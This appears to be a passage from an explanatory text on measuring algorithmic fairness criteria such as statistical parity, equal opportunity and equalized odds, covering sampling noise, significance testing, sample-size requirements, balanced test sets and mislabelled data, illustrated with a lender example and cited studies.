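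When the true gap is zero, the measured absolute gap averages about 0.8 standard errors. For the lender's standard errors, that is 0.08 for EOD, 0.05 for AOD and 0.02 for SPD, so noise alone can make equal opportunity look hardest to satisfy. With the lender's true TPR gap of 0.10, the measured EOD would average 0.12.

Averaging absolute gaps over many random splits doesn't remove this bias, because absolute gaps are never negative and so can't cancel out. In the earlier credit result, the figures from Li and colleagues imply an FPR gap of 0.025 between men and women, slightly larger than the SPD of 0.021. Their test sets contain about 1,320 defaulters. If half of these are women, an FPR gap of about 0.02 would appear on average even with no true difference. The credit task is therefore poor evidence that equalized odds is harder to satisfy than statistical parity.

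When there are many groups, Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance of the groups' rates and subtracting the average squared standard error to correct for sampling noise. Testers often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test data and so adds that noise a second time. The correction then has to be nearly twice as large. In simulations of 100 groups with identical true rates, the uncorrected 95% intervals missed the true variance of zero in all 1,000 runs, while the doubly corrected intervals contained it in more than 99% of them.

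Lum and colleagues then tested a classifier on Adult, where the smallest racial group made up 0.9% of the test set. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in TPR between racial groups and between age groups. After the correction, the intervals included zero, so the data could no longer rule out equal TPRs.

### Testing two error rates at once

A significance test for equalized odds needs two parts, one for the TPRs and one for the FPRs, and the classifier fails if either part detects a gap. If each part has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. With the Bonferroni correction, the tester runs each part at 2.5%, which brings the combined chance below 5%. The tester then needs about a quarter more people to detect a gap of the same size equally reliably.

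*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) applied this correction to four models trained on records of people released on parole in the US state of Georgia. The favourable outcome is a prediction of no reoffending, and a positive gap favours white people. The AOD column is calculated from the two error-rate gaps.

| Model | SPD | TPR gap | FPR gap | AOD |
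|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.023 | 0.042 | −0.001 | 0.022 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.049 | 0.071 | 0.018 | 0.045 |
| Random forest | 0.064 | 0.088 | 0.029 | 0.059 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.047 | 0.054 | 0.022 | 0.038 |

All four models failed on TPR, and all except logistic regression also failed on FPR, so all four violate equalized odds. But every gap in the table is below 0.1, so the same models would pass all the criteria at the usual tolerance. With enough data, even a small gap can be statistically significant.

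Joshi's test statistics are far too large because Joshi treats 250 rounds of cross-validation as independent samples, although the models share nearly all their training data. The statistics imply a standard error of about 0.001 for the TPR gap. Joshi describes the dataset as having 250,000 records, but Zaccour and colleagues count 25,835 people, of whom 10,931 did not reoffend. With that many people, the standard error is closer to 0.01. The TPR gaps are still at least four standard errors from zero, so the conclusion about equalized odds holds. Joshi also tests only for bias against Black people, and so would miss an FPR gap in their favour, which equalized odds forbids too.

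### How many people a guarantee requires

In *FaiREE*, Li, Zou and Zhang (2022) calculate the sample size a developer needs to guarantee a fairness criterion. Their method adjusts the cut-offs of an existing score.

1. It ranks the scores separately within each cell.
2. It keeps the pairs of cut-offs whose chance of exceeding the tolerance is low enough.
3. From these, it picks the pair with the fewest estimated errors.

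The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, provided that the data used to choose the cut-offs contain enough people. For a tolerance α and a failure probability δ, the minimum numbers are

- equalized odds: log(δ/4) / log(1 − α) people in each of the four cells
- equal opportunity: log(δ/2) / log(1 − α) qualified people in each group
- statistical parity: log(δ/2) / log(1 − α) people in each group, qualified or not.

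Equalized odds divides δ by 4 because there are two gaps and each can be too large in either direction. With α and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives log(0.0125) / log(0.95) = 85.4, which rounds up to 86 people per cell. For the other two criteria it gives 71.9, which rounds up to 72. Only a tenth of Group B is qualified, so the lender needs many more people from that group than these per-cell counts.

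| Criterion | Minimum count | People from Group A | People from Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 72 per group | 72 | 72 |
| Equal opportunity | 72 qualified per group | 240 | 720 |
| Equalized odds | 86 in each of four cells | 287 | 860 |

Most of the increase comes from counting only qualified people, which multiplies the number needed from Group B by ten. Adding the second error rate raises that number by only about a fifth.

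These minimums guarantee that a suitable pair of cut-offs exists, but the classifier may still be useless. The calculation behind them allows cut-offs at the highest scores among qualified people, which would reject almost everyone. On Adult, FaiREE was 84.5% accurate with equal opportunity at a tolerance of 0.07, but only 51.2% accurate with equalized odds, which is worse than predicting a low income for everyone. At a tolerance of 0.1, accuracy under equalized odds rose to 84.5%.

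Measuring a finished classifier's gaps precisely can take far more people. To estimate its TPR gap to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the lender would need about 750 qualified people from each group, and therefore about 7,500 people from Group B. The same precision would take about 2,000 people from Group B for AOD and fewer than 400 for SPD.

### Balanced and natural test sets

When one group has few qualified people, a tester can build a test set with equal numbers in all four combinations of group and qualification. This gives a steadier TPR but changes what SPD measures. Because half of each group is then qualified, the selection rate is the mean of the TPR and the FPR, so SPD equals the signed average odds difference in size and can't exceed AOD. On this test set, the lender's selection rates would become 0.34 and 0.26, and SPD would drop from 0.168 to 0.08, while EOD stayed at 0.10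 and AOD at 0.08.

When Li and colleagues replaced balanced Adult records with random ones in April 2026, SPD rose the most, by 138%, because the base-rate term is zero in a balanced set. The same change would raise the lender's SPD by 110%.

The upward bias in small samples is a likely reason for the smaller rises in EOD (50%) and AOD (36%). With sex as the protected attribute, the balanced set has 128 high-earning women and the random set has about 19. If the TPRs are near one half, the standard error of the TPR gap is about 0.06 in the balanced set and 0.12 in the random set. With no true gaps, EOD would then be about twice as high on average in the random set, while AOD would be only about 50% higher, because the random set has plenty of low earners for estimating the FPR gap.

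*Whence Is A Model Fair?* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared full test sets with balanced subsets on eight tasks and found a less consistent pattern. Balancing lowered SPD in five tasks and raised it in three. It lowered EOD in three, raised it in four and left it unchanged in one. Some of this is probably noise, since balancing discarded at least 85% of the Adult test set. One of the increases in SPD looks like a copying error, because the balanced results for Adult with race match those for Adult with sex on all eight measures.

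One balanced test set is enough to measure all three criteria if it is sampled at random within each combination of group and true label. It gives good estimates of each group's TPR and FPR, and weighting these by the group's real base rate gives its selection rate.

### Missing and wrong labels

Equal opportunity and average odds need true labels, while statistical parity does not. A lender normally lacks many of these labels. It can see which of the 236 people it selected in Group A repay their loans, but it can't tell how many of the 764 people it refused would have repaid. Without another source of labels, it can't calculate the TPR or the FPR.

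Labels can also be wrong. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) analysed whether a firm's cut-offs, set to satisfy a fairness criterion on flawed labels, still satisfy it on the correct ones. In their main case, earlier decision-makers wrongly recorded some qualified people in the disadvantaged group, at random, as unqualified. Statistical parity and equal opportunity still hold, but equal false positive rates and equalized odds don't.

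For example, suppose the lender's records wrongly list a random 20 of Group B's 100 qualified people as unqualified. The lender still selects half of the other 80, so the measured TPR doesn't change. It also selects 10 of the 20 mislabeled people, who now count as unqualified, so the measured FPR rises from 0.02 to 28 / 920 = 0.03. AOD drops slightly, so the error against Group B makes the lender look a little fairer to Group B.

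Other errors affect different criteria. Liao and Naghizadeh also analyse unqualified members of the advantaged group whom the records list as qualified. If the records mislabelled 70 of Group A's 700 unqualified people this way, the group's measured TPR would fall from 0.60 to 0.502, because the lender refuses most of those 70. The measured equal opportunity gap would almost disappear, although the lender's decisions hadn't changed.

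| Labels | SPD | EOD | AOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.168 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 20% of Group B's qualified people recorded as unqualified | 0.168 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| 10% of Group A's unqualified people recorded as qualified | 0.168 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

Equal opportunity withstands the error in the second row only because the mistakes are random. If earlier decision-makers had mostly overlooked qualified people with low scores, the people still labelled "qualified" would include too many high scorers, and the measured TPR would be too high. Zaccour and colleagues chose SPD for their recidivism audits because past racial bias in police rearrests makes the true labels suspect.
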